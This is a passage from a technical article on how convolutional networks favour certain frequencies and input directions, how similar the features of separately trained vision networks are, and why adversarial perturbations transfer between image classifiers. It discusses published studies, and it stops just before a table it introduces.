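Every image is a sum of striped patterns that fade smoothly between light and dark, with different widths, orientations and strengths. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern. Broad stripes have a low spatial frequency and narrow stripes have a high one. A uniform image has frequency 0, which corresponds to mean brightness, the only property that a shift-invariant linear classifier can use. The highest frequency that a row of pixels can represent is a strict alternation of light and dark. In a photograph, the low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and shade, and the high frequencies carry fine texture and the sharpness of edges.

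### What a filter does to a wave

Weight sharing makes frequency a natural way to describe convolution. Write a wave along a row of pixels as $x[n]=e^{i\omega n}$, a shorthand that combines a cosine and a sine, with $\omega$ running from 0 for a uniform row to $\pi$ for strict alternation. A filter $w$ turns it into

$$
(w*x)[n]=\sum_k w[k]\,e^{i\omega(n+k)}=\Big(\sum_k w[k]\,e^{i\omega k}\Big)e^{i\omega n}.
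$$

The bracket does not depend on $n$, so the output is the same wave multiplied by a fixed number. The size of that number is the filter's response at frequency $\omega$. A convolution can strengthen, weaken or displace a wave but cannot change its frequency, whereas ReLU, subsampling and layers without weight sharing can.

The simplest example is an average of two neighbouring pixels, as in a small average-pooling layer. Its response is $|1+e^{i\omega}|/2=\cos(\omega/2)$:

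| Frequency | Row of pixels | After averaging | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| half the maximum | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.71 |
| maximum | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the output is a wave of height 0.71 whose peaks fall between pixels. Averaging therefore preserves broad patterns and removes the finest ones.

The vertical-edge filter responds most strongly at half the maximum frequency. Each of its rows, −1, 0, 1, subtracts pixels that are two places apart, so the result is zero for both a uniform row of pixels and an alternating one. The frequencies a network uses therefore depend on the filters it learns, not on convolution alone.

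### Few frequencies instead of many

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) works out which filters training favours in a simplified case. The networks have no ReLU, so each one computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $\beta\cdot x$, however many layers it has. A fully connected network and a convolutional network with filters as wide as the image can both produce any weight vector $\beta$. If a linear boundary can separate the training classes, many choices of $\beta$ fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent finds a different one for each architecture.

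For a fully connected network of any depth with a single output, training approaches the direction of the shortest $\beta$ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The penalty is the ordinary norm $\|\beta\|_2$. For a convolutional network of $L$ layers, the last of them fully connected, the penalty is

$$
\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}=\Big(\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2},
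$$

where $\hat\beta[d]$ is the strength of $\beta$ at frequency $d$.

The exponent arises because convolutions combine by multiplication. Each layer multiplies a wave by its own response, so $\hat\beta[d]$ is a product of $L$ numbers, one per layer. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. For a product of size $b$, the sum of the squares of the $L$ numbers is smallest when each has size $b^{1/L}$, which gives a sum of $L\,b^{2/L}$.

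For example, in an image of two pixels, the classifier $(1,0)$ uses only the left pixel, and $(0.71,0.71)$ uses both equally. Both have length 1, so the fully connected penalty is the same for both. But the single-pixel classifier has strength 0.71 at both frequency 0 and the maximum frequency, while the other has strength 1 at frequency 0 only. The convolutional penalty for the classifier that uses both pixels is 1 at every depth. For the single-pixel classifier, it is 1.41 with two layers, 2 with three and 2.83 with four.

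Convolution thus favours solutions that use few frequencies, and this preference grows stronger with depth. It does not favour low frequencies over high ones, since $(0.71,-0.71)$, which responds only to the maximum frequency, also has a penalty of 1. The proofs assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. For networks with more than two layers, they show only that training reaches a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be its minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues also left open what happens when filters are narrower than the image, as they are in nearly every practical network.

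### Small filters and fine detail

A filter that is narrow in space must be broad in frequency, by the Fourier uncertainty principle. For example, a filter with a single non-zero weight copies the image, so it responds equally to all frequencies. A filter that averages an entire row responds only to frequency 0. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that small filters therefore push networks towards fine detail, and that this is why adversarial perturbations contain so much of it.

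They tested the idea by adding artificial clues to CIFAR-10. For each class, they drew a random pattern and added it to the frequency spectrum of all that class's images, in both the training and the test set. In one version, the pattern occupied a random selection of frequencies. When they reduced that selection from about 20 to about 10 per cent of all frequencies, the accuracy of a fully connected linear network fell from 53.3 to 45.3 per cent, while that of a full-width convolutional linear network rose from 70.3 to 79.6 per cent, as expected if the convolutional network prefers to use few frequencies. Accuracy also moved in opposite directions when the two types of network used ReLU, which suggests that the preference extends beyond linear networks.

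In another version, the pattern occupied a ring of low, medium or high frequencies. Natural images contain much less energy at high frequencies, so Ortega Caro and colleagues made the high-frequency clue a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one. All the linear networks learned the low-frequency clue almost perfectly. With the clues in the other two bands, their test accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

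| Linear network | Medium, 1 hidden layer | Medium, 3 hidden layers | High, 1 hidden layer | High, 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, small filters | 50.0 | 94.2 | 53.6 | 98.5 |
| Convolution, full-width filters | 41.0 | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected | 41.5 | 46.4 | 41.4 | 41.2 |
| Local, without weight sharing | 44.4 | 47.4 | 46.2 | 54.7 |

Such networks score about 40 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10, so the full-width and fully connected networks made almost no use of the high-frequency clue. The difference must again come from what the networks learn in training. Locality alone raised accuracy only to 54.7 per cent, and weight sharing alone did not raise it at all. The large effect required both, together with depth. The clue is also an extreme example of a non-robust feature, because it predicts the label but is so faint that a tiny perturbation could reverse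 it.

The perturbations that fooled networks with small shared filters also had more high-frequency energy than those that fooled the other designs. However, the spectrum of the learned weights only loosely matched that of the perturbations, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.50 across the architectures. Ortega Caro and colleagues explain that the match is loose because an attack needs only some of a network's features to change its answer.

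The effect also depends on the images. On MNIST, where fine detail carries little information about the digit, perturbations had similar spectra for all the architectures. The team's expanded study, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), covered five datasets and again found that MNIST and Fashion-MNIST behaved differently from the rest. Its abstract overstates the result by describing the effect as independent of the training dataset. The study also tested filters from 3 by 3 to 32 by 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Networks with larger filters had a smaller share of their learned weights' energy at high frequencies, and this trend was stronger in deeper networks.

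### A gap in the theorem

Ortega Caro and colleagues also state a theorem: making each filter of a linear convolutional network narrower concentrates more of the whole network's energy at high frequencies. Their main text supports it with the inequality

$$
\|\hat\beta\|_2\le\prod_l\|\hat w_l\|_2 ,
$$

where $\hat w_l$ is the spectrum of the filter in layer $l$. This is an upper limit on the network's total strength. It does not show how that strength divides between low and high frequencies, so it cannot show that the high ones grow.

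The appendix uses shares of energy instead, but its argument fails at two points. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the high-frequency share of a narrow filter, but this does not imply that narrowing a filter raises its share. For example, on a circular row of four pixels, the filter 1, −1, 1, −1 has all its energy at the maximum frequency, while the cropped filter 1, −1, 0, 0 has only half of its own energy there.

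The appendix then combines the layers by assuming that the network's low-frequency share cannot exceed the product of the filters' low-frequency shares. Two copies of the filter 1, 1, 0, 0 are a counterexample. Each has half its energy at frequency 0, so the assumed limit for the pair is a quarter, but together they form the filter 1, 2, 1, 0, which has two-thirds of its energy there.

The mathematics does establish that small filters cannot remove fine detail cleanly. Stacked layers multiply their frequency responses, so depth strengthens whatever frequency preference the filters already have. The training images partly determine that preference. The case for a high-frequency preference therefore depends on the experiments, and the MNIST result fits this weaker reading of the mathematics better than it fits the theorem.

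### Vision transformers and self-attention

If small shared filters cause the preference for fine detail, models without them should show less of it. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to roughly 80 per cent accuracy and stopped training a ResNet-18 at about the same level. PGD perturbations computed on the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those computed on the ResNet. Smaller patches shifted the perturbations towards higher frequencies, in line with the results for small filters. Giving each patch position its own weights, which removed the implicit convolution in the patch-cutting step, shifted them further towards low frequencies.

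Stopping the ResNet early probably made the difference look smaller than it is. In another of the team's experiments, a ResNet-18's perturbations shifted from low to high frequencies during training.

The transformers' architecture changed the kind of perturbation that worked, but the models were no harder to fool. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and 1,000 steps, the attack succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of images for every transformer.

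Caro and colleagues later compared pretrained ImageNet models by the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. Convolutional networks had the highest values and vision transformers had lower ones. Hybrids of the two fell in between, as did models built from fully connected layers. This ranking agrees with the CIFAR-10 comparison but is weaker evidence, because the pretrained models also differ in how their developers trained them.

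Self-attention may contribute to the difference because it takes weighted averages, as the two-pixel filter does. If its weights depended only on the distance between tokens, a uniform pattern would pass through unchanged and no wave would be amplified. The edge filter can suppress uniform areas only because it has negative weights. In a real transformer, attention weights depend on the image, and they smooth very little when they fall almost entirely on one token. Residual connections also carry fine detail past the attention step.

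### How pooling restricts what a network can learn

Pooling can pull in the opposite direction from small filters. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), the test was a set of artificial problems that differ only in which pattern carries the label. Every image is a greyscale square of 32 by 32 pixels,

$$
x=\epsilon\,y\,v+\text{noise},
$$

where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, and $v$ is a fixed pattern of length 1. The noise has no component along $v$, so a linear classifier that measures only $v\cdot x$ is always right. The researchers used striped patterns of different frequencies for $v$, made the noise in every other direction three times as strong as the signal, and trained each network on 10,000 images.

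ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models fitted nearly all the training images for every choice of $v$, but for many frequencies they did badly on new images because they had memorised the noise instead of finding the pattern. Logistic regression, a single linear layer, did better. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, accuracy became much more even across frequencies. Removing pooling increases a network's capacity, so excess capacity cannot have been the problem.

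Pooling with the two-pixel average, for example, erases a label carried by alternating light and dark pixels. A signal at a slightly lower frequency survives, but only weakly. When the layer then keeps every second value, each high-frequency wave becomes indistinguishable from a low-frequency one, so the weakened signal mixes with low-frequency noise that the average barely reduced.

Pooling also affects patterns that later layers could in principle restore. In a simplified linear model, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that the useful pattern's contribution to the curvature of the loss is proportional to the square of the pooling response. This contribution helps determine how fast training finds the pattern. The two-pixel average has a response of 0.71 at half the maximum frequency, so the contribution there is half as large as at frequency 0.

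### Finding an architecture's preferred directions

Stripes need not be the patterns that best describe a given network. To find its own preferred patterns without training it thousands of times, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reduced the problem to two samples, $x$ and $x+v$, with opposite labels. They call this pair a discriminative dipole. An untrained network $f$ distinguishes the two samples well if its output changes a lot between them, and for small $v$ the change is approximately $v\cdot\nabla_x f(x)$. Squaring this and averaging over many random initialisations $\theta$ gives

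$$
\mathbb E_\theta\big[(v\cdot\nabla_x f)^2\big]=v^{\top}G\,v,\qquad G=\mathbb E_\theta\big[\nabla_x f\,\nabla_x f^{\top}\big].
$$

The eigenvectors of $G$ are mutually perpendicular patterns, and each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the untrained network is, on average, to the corresponding pattern. The architecture's neural anisotropy directions are these eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue. Calculating them requires no training data.

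Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A filter with weights $\theta_1,\theta_2$ slides over three pixels, and the network averages its two outputs:

$$
f(x)=\tfrac12\big(\theta_1x_1+(\theta_1+\theta_2)x_2+\theta_2x_3\big).
$$

If the two weights are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, then

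$$
G\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,2,1)$, $(-1,0,1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$, with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. The smooth pattern, $(1,2,1)$, has the largest eigenvalue. The alternating pattern, $(1,-1,1)$, has an eigenvalue of zero because the output for it is zero whatever the filter weights are, so training can't make this network use it.

For full-sized networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated $G$ from random initialisations and repeated the artificial problems with the resulting directions as $v$. Accuracy fell steadily from the first direction to the last. It had not done so when they ordered the stripes by frequency. The directions differ so much between architectures that the researchers describe them as a signature. ResNet-18's directions look like combs of separate spikes in the frequency spectrum, and DenseNet-121's do not run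 in order from low to high frequency.

The directions also matter for photographs. The researchers planted a clue to the class in the CIFAR-10 training images but not in the test images. When the clue lay along one of the first directions, ResNet-18 relied on it and learned little else, so its test accuracy was very low. The network did not use a clue along one of the last directions, and it classified the test images almost as well as usual. The researchers also reversed the order of the directions in every image, moving content from the first direction to the last and so on. This rotation loses no information, and several convolutional networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but they were much less accurate on new images.

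### Whether the directions survive training

Gradient attacks follow the input gradient, and $G$ describes the directions that this gradient favours before training. These directions can help explain attacks on a trained network only if training preserves them. Movahedi and colleagues conjecture that it largely does. They argue that early in training $G$ changes approximately in proportion to $GSG$, where $S$ is the covariance of the training images. If the network is insensitive to a pattern $v$, so that $Gv=0$, then $GSGv=0$ as well, however much the images vary along $v$. They prove a version of this for a linear convolutional network with global average pooling. Their geometric invariance hypothesis extends the idea to other architectures and to all of training.

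In one of their experiments, two classes form a small and a large circle in some plane of a high-dimensional space, with noise in all other directions. A fully connected network with one hidden layer can learn the circular boundary in any plane. ResNet-18 seldom learns a boundary that works on new data when the plane is random, but it succeeds when both axes of the plane lie along directions that $G$ favours.

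Movahedi and colleagues also relabelled CIFAR-10 images according to their content along a single direction. LeNet (an early convolutional network), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer all fitted the training set completely. But all three were less accurate on new images when the direction was further down the list, so transformers have preferred directions too.

The hypothesis has limits. In one experiment, ResNet-18 struggled to fit even the training data along disfavoured directions, but succeeded when a larger dataset increased the number of training steps. The difficulty returned when the researchers kept the number of steps constant. This suggests that long training can move a network away from its initial geometry. In their experiments on photographs, the researchers also left out the normalisation layers that standard versions of ResNet-18 and the vision transformer contain.

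They also prove that, before training, a convolutional network with ReLU but without pooling or residual connections has no preferred direction, because $G$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. Convolution alone therefore does not create the initial preferences. The preference for planted high-frequency clues in networks with a fully connected last layer instead of pooling must have developed during training.

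### From frequencies to transfer

Without normalisation layers, $G$ depends on the architecture and the random initialisation but not on the training images. Two ResNet-18s trained on different photographs would therefore start with the same preferred directions. If training preserves these directions, a perturbation that exploits them in one network should affect the other. A DenseNet starts with different directions, so the argument is much weaker for transfer between architecture families. Even within a family, the argument is an inference, because these studies examined what networks learn and how to attack them directly.

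Perturbations still often transfer between families. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM perturbations computed on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more than half the time, but fooled the basic ViT far less often. A shared sensitivity to fine detail would fit this pattern, since both convolutional networks apply small filters across the whole image and the transformer does not. Shared training data could also explain the transfer to VGG-16, but not, by itself, why the perturbations fooled the transformer so much less often.

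Convolutional models may not all favour the same frequencies. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2026) extended the analysis to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A widely used convolutional diffusion model had particular trouble with low-frequency data, and its default method of resizing feature maps made its responses lopsided. Generating images is a different task from classifying them, but the result shows how much a single design choice can alter a convolutional network's preferences.

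## Which visual features separately trained networks share

An architecture's built-in assumptions matter for transfer only if separately trained networks end up using similar features. Several studies have tested this, but they define similarity in different ways.

### Edges, colours and the first layers

The resemblance is clearest in the first layer. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues observe that networks trained on photographs nearly always learn the same two kinds of first-layer filter. Gabor filters respond to small patches of stripes of a particular width and angle, and the other kind responds to blobs of colour. Both appear with different datasets and even in networks trained without labels. They are so common that researchers who get anything else suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

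Filters in deeper layers are harder to compare by eye, so Yosinski and colleagues tested whether features learned for one task were useful for another. This reuse, called transfer learning, involves copying weights from one network into another, whereas a transfer attack does not change the target network's weights.

The researchers randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A, kept their weights fixed, and trained new upper layers on B. If the combined network is as accurate as one trained entirely on B, the copied features are general. As a control, they repeated the procedure with layers copied from network B.

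The first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy, the third with a small loss, and the fourth to seventh with larger ones. The control also lost accuracy, though its frozen layers came from the same task, and it lost the most when the copy ended at the fourth or fifth layer. Neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and new layers trained on top of frozen ones do not always recover that fit. This explained most of the loss at layers three to five, while specialised features explained most of it at layers six and seven. When A contained only man-made objects and B only natural ones, the loss reached 25 percentage points by the last copied layer, compared with 8 for the random halves.

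The decline with depth may partly reflect the network they used. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) repeated the man-made and natural split with a ResNet-50 and modern training methods. The network kept 92.5 per cent of its accuracy even with all 49 convolutional layers copied and frozen. Smaller ResNets kept much less, so the later layers of a deeper network are not necessarily more specialised.

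Both experiments measure whether features are useful, not whether two networks learn them independently. A feature copied from A can work well for B even if a network trained on B would never have learned it.

### Matching individual units

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four AlexNet-style networks on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random initial weights. They recorded how strongly each unit (here, one feature map) responded across the validation images, then calculated the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the same layer of another.

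Many units had a nearly perfect counterpart, with a correlation close to 1, but others had none. The worst-matched units in the first layer had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their best partner. On average, the matches were closest in the first convolutional layer and poorest in the fourth. Mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, gave much the same result.

A missing counterpart does not always mean that the second network lacks the information. As Li, Yosinski and colleagues suggest, one network might use six filters to describe faces where another uses five, and one of the six would then have no partner. Two networks can also distribute the same information differently among their units. Suppose that two units in network A and two in network B respond to four images as follows:

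| Unit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B1 = A1 + A2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B2 = A2 − A1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

B's responses are A's responses rotated and scaled up, so a later layer could compute the same functions from either. This is true even though no unit in B has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in A.

### Comparing whole layers

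Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a score that ignores such rotations, centred kernel alignment (CKA). According to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), it is now one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks. Let $X$ contain one network's responses, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ contain the other network's responses to the same images. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

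$$
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},
$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared matches between all pairs of units, and the denominator removes the effect of overall scale. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of images that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. In the example above, the numerator is 64 and the denominator is $4\sqrt2\times8\sqrt2=64$, so the score is 1.

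To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression, the next best method they tried.

The early layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 were similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, but the later layers were not. Trained networks had little in common with untrained ones, so the similarity does not come from the architecture alone. Even two networks trained on the same images matched closely in only part of what they represented. In the last layer before the classifier, which had 64 units, they shared only about ten directions, roughly one for each CIFAR-10 class.

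### Filters that recur at every depth

An ordinary convolution detects spatial patterns and mixes channels in one step, which makes the two operations hard to study separately. Depthwise-separable networks use a separate layer for each. Each depthwise filter covers a single channel, and a pointwise layer of 1 by 1 filters then mixes the channels at each position.

Babaiee and colleagues used this separation to test spatial filters on their own. They trained a ConvNeXt, a recent network of this kind, on man-made objects, then copied only its depthwise filters into a new network for natural objects. The new network's accuracy was 86.9 per cent, the same as with filters trained on the natural objects. Accuracy was still 86.2 per cent when they shuffled the copied filters among layers, and 86.9 per cent when they repeated only the filters from the first three layers throughout the network.

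The filters even worked across architectures. The researchers took filters from a HorNet trained on photographs of food and put them in a ConvNeXt, which has quite different building blocks. This ConvNeXt identified cat and dog breeds with 55.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.4 per cent for one whose filters came from a ConvNeXt already trained on those breeds.

Pointwise layers were much less reusable. On five of six datasets, accuracy fell even when the copied layers came from a network trained on the same images. On the food photographs, it fell from 87.6 to 63.6 per cent. This does not prove that pointwise layers are specialised, because freezing them also separates layers that had learned to work together.

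A follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025), compared the shapes of the learned filters more directly. The researchers compressed the filters of trained networks, drew 50 representative shapes and repeatedly discarded the one whose removal did the least harm. Accuracy dropped sharply once fewer than about eight remained. They then replaced each of the 49,632 depthwise filters in the largest ConvNeXtV2 model with a scaled copy of the closest of eight selected shapes, plus a constant. Without retraining, ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3 to 82.8 per cent, compared with a fall to about 0.1 per cent when they used eight random shapes.

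The eight shapes came from a small ConvNeXtV2. They also approximated the filters of HorNet models, though accuracy fell by five or six points. One shape is a blur, one subtracts the surroundings from the centre, and the others measure brightness differences in various directions. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) reports that a reduced ConvNeXt was almost as accurate with idealised versions of the shapes, built from Gaussian blurs and differences, as with trained filters.

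Separately trained networks of this type therefore learn similar spatial filters at every depth. But their outputs also depend on how the pointwise layers combine those filters, and there is no comparable evidence that the networks combine them in similar ways.

### The case for texture

Recurring filters do not show which properties of an object a network uses to recognise it. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images whose shape and texture came from different objects. For example, they gave a cat the skin of an elephant using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks.

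The score is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent, VGG-16 17.2 per cent and AlexNet 42.9 per cent.

A result by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, published in 2019, suggested why. Their BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that can use only small patches of the image and cannot relate distant patches to each other. Geirhos and colleagues give the following top-5 accuracies on ImageNet, the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses:

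| Model | Largest patch it can use | Top-5 accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 by 17 pixels | 80.3 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4 |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9 |

Small patches contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 may still use larger features, and a patch 33 pixels wide can include an eye or part of a wheel as well as fur.

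The convolutional architecture does not force a network to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the preference for texture to ordinary training practice. Standard training uses random crops, some covering as little as 8 per cent of a photograph, which often cut off an object's outline. Switching to central crops raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. In separate experiments, they kept random crops but made them larger, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. Together these changes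 raised the share to 62.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

Architecture and the training objective had smaller effects. Models that used self-attention instead of convolution had about the same preference for texture as ordinary convolutional networks. Hermann and colleagues also recovered more information about shape from the networks' later layers than the networks used in their decisions.

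### Local shape instead of texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict test did not isolate texture. They make three criticisms of its design:

- The "texture" images also carried colour and pieces of shape. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had often used pictures of many copies of the object, such as a crowd of bottles, and parts of those outlines survived the style transfer.
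- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it. A network that pools evidence over all positions would favour it for that reason alone.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

They also object that a forced choice shows which cue is more conspicuous, not which one a network needs. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same images, this time with written labels instead of icons.

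To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To suppress global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
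|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93 | 95 | 65 |
| EfficientNet | 89 | 87 | 24 |
| ViT | 92 | 93 | 64 |

The standard ResNet-50 stayed fairly accurate when images lost fine texture or the overall arrangement of parts, but not when the parts themselves were broken up. With a modern training recipe, it kept more than twice as much accuracy on the broken-up images, close to what the ViT kept. Training does not fully explain the difference, because the convolutional EfficientNet was as vulnerable as the standard ResNet-50 despite its own modern recipe.

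The columns are harder to compare with one another because the suppression was not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between 80 and 28 per cent. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, and some modern training methods cover parts of images, which may prepare a network for such damage. The scores also depend on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it a probability above one half. When the researchers accepted the most probable answer instead, the standard network scored 36 per cent with local shape suppressed, and the modern one 67 per cent.

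The results nevertheless rule out the simple explanation that a standard ResNet-50 recognises objects from tiny patches of surface pattern. About 60 per cent of the 9 by 9 patches in the shuffled pictures lie entirely within one piece, so shuffling does not change them. A network that only added up evidence from such patches would probably have kept more than 28 per cent of its accuracy.

The preferred cue also varies with the training images. Burgert and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 design relied more on texture when trained on aerial photographs, while networks trained on medical images relied more on colour. A fixed preference for texture therefore no longer describes convolutional networks well. Good evidence still supports the claim that standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on structure within small regions, whether called texture or local shape, and that training can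 weaken this reliance.

### Similar features and shared weaknesses

If two networks have the same edge filter, a perturbation that changes the filter's response in one network also changes it in the other. Whether either network then mislabels the image depends on how its later layers process the change, and later layers tend to be less alike across networks than early layers.

Two networks can also have a high CKA score when some of their features differ, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which responses vary most. Suppose two networks each have a strong unit with responses of 10, 10, −10 and −10 to four images. Each also has a weak unit, with responses of 1, −1, 1 and −1 in one network and 1, −1, −1 and 1 in the other. The weak units are uncorrelated, yet the networks' CKA is 0.9999.

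A classifier can still give a weak unit a large weight. An attacker who reverses that unit with a small perturbation may change the first network's prediction without affecting the second's. Conversely, two networks with a low CKA score may share one faint but predictive pattern, a non-robust feature, and an attack on it could fool both. Measuring shared weaknesses therefore requires comparing how networks respond to perturbed images as well as ordinary ones.

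## Why a perturbation carries over to another network

A transfer attack relies on a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raising the victim's. For small changes, whether it does depends on the angle between the two networks' input gradients.

### The alignment condition

Let $g_s$ be the surrogate's input gradient at some image and $g_v$ the victim's. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the victim's loss by about $\delta\cdot g_v$. The attacker does not know $g_v$, so they take a step of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ along $g_s$ instead:

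$$
\delta=\epsilon\,\frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|_2},\qquad
\Delta J_v\approx\delta\cdot g_v=\epsilon\,\|g_v\|_2\cos\theta ,
$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. An attacker with full access to the victim would step along $g_v$ itself, which gives a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives transfer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive this result and extend it to other norms.

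Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the victim's gradient has length 2, and the victim's prediction changes once its loss has risen by 0.3. A white-box step raises the loss by 1. A transferred step raises it by $0.5\times2\times\cos\theta$, so it succeeds if the cosine is at least 0.3, which allows the gradients to be as much as 72 degrees apart.

Chance alone would not produce even this loose alignment. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.003 for the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. A random step would therefore change the loss by about 0.003, a hundredth of the change required for the attack to succeed.

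Larger perturbations need less alignment with the victim's gradient. At the usual limit of $\epsilon=16/255$ per pixel, a sign perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 24. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula requires a cosine of only 0.006 between perturbation and gradient. But the formula assumes that the victim's loss rises at a constant rate, and that rate can change a great deal over such a distance.

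### Measured alignment and shared directions

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They used linear models, kernel methods, small fully connected networks and forests of decision trees, and trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 images. Attacks kept more of their white-box effect after transfer when the surrogate's and victim's gradients were better aligned on unaltered images.

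The formula also contains the length of the victim's gradient. Within each type of model, the versions with weaker regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) had longer gradients and were easier to fool. Gradient length does not work for comparing vulnerability between types, because a weakly regularised logistic regression had the longest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable model.

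Strong regularisation made surrogates more useful to the attacker. Demontis and colleagues trained each surrogate on ten different samples of images and measured how much its loss varied between them. Perturbations transferred worse when the loss varied more, presumably because some peaks in the loss were specific to the sample. Simple models therefore made better surrogates, and they were also less vulnerable to attack. Tests on Android malware gave similar results. None of the models in these tests was convolutional, so the results support the geometric explanation but don't show whether convolution affects transfer.

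In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the separate directions that two networks are both vulnerable to. If $k$ mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, then $k\alpha^2$ cannot exceed 1, because the squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. In the example above, $\alpha$ is 0.3, so there can be at most 11 such directions.

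They built sets of perpendicular perturbations on this principle, with an $\ell_2$ length of at most 5, for networks trained on MNIST digits. The table gives the average number of successful directions per image:

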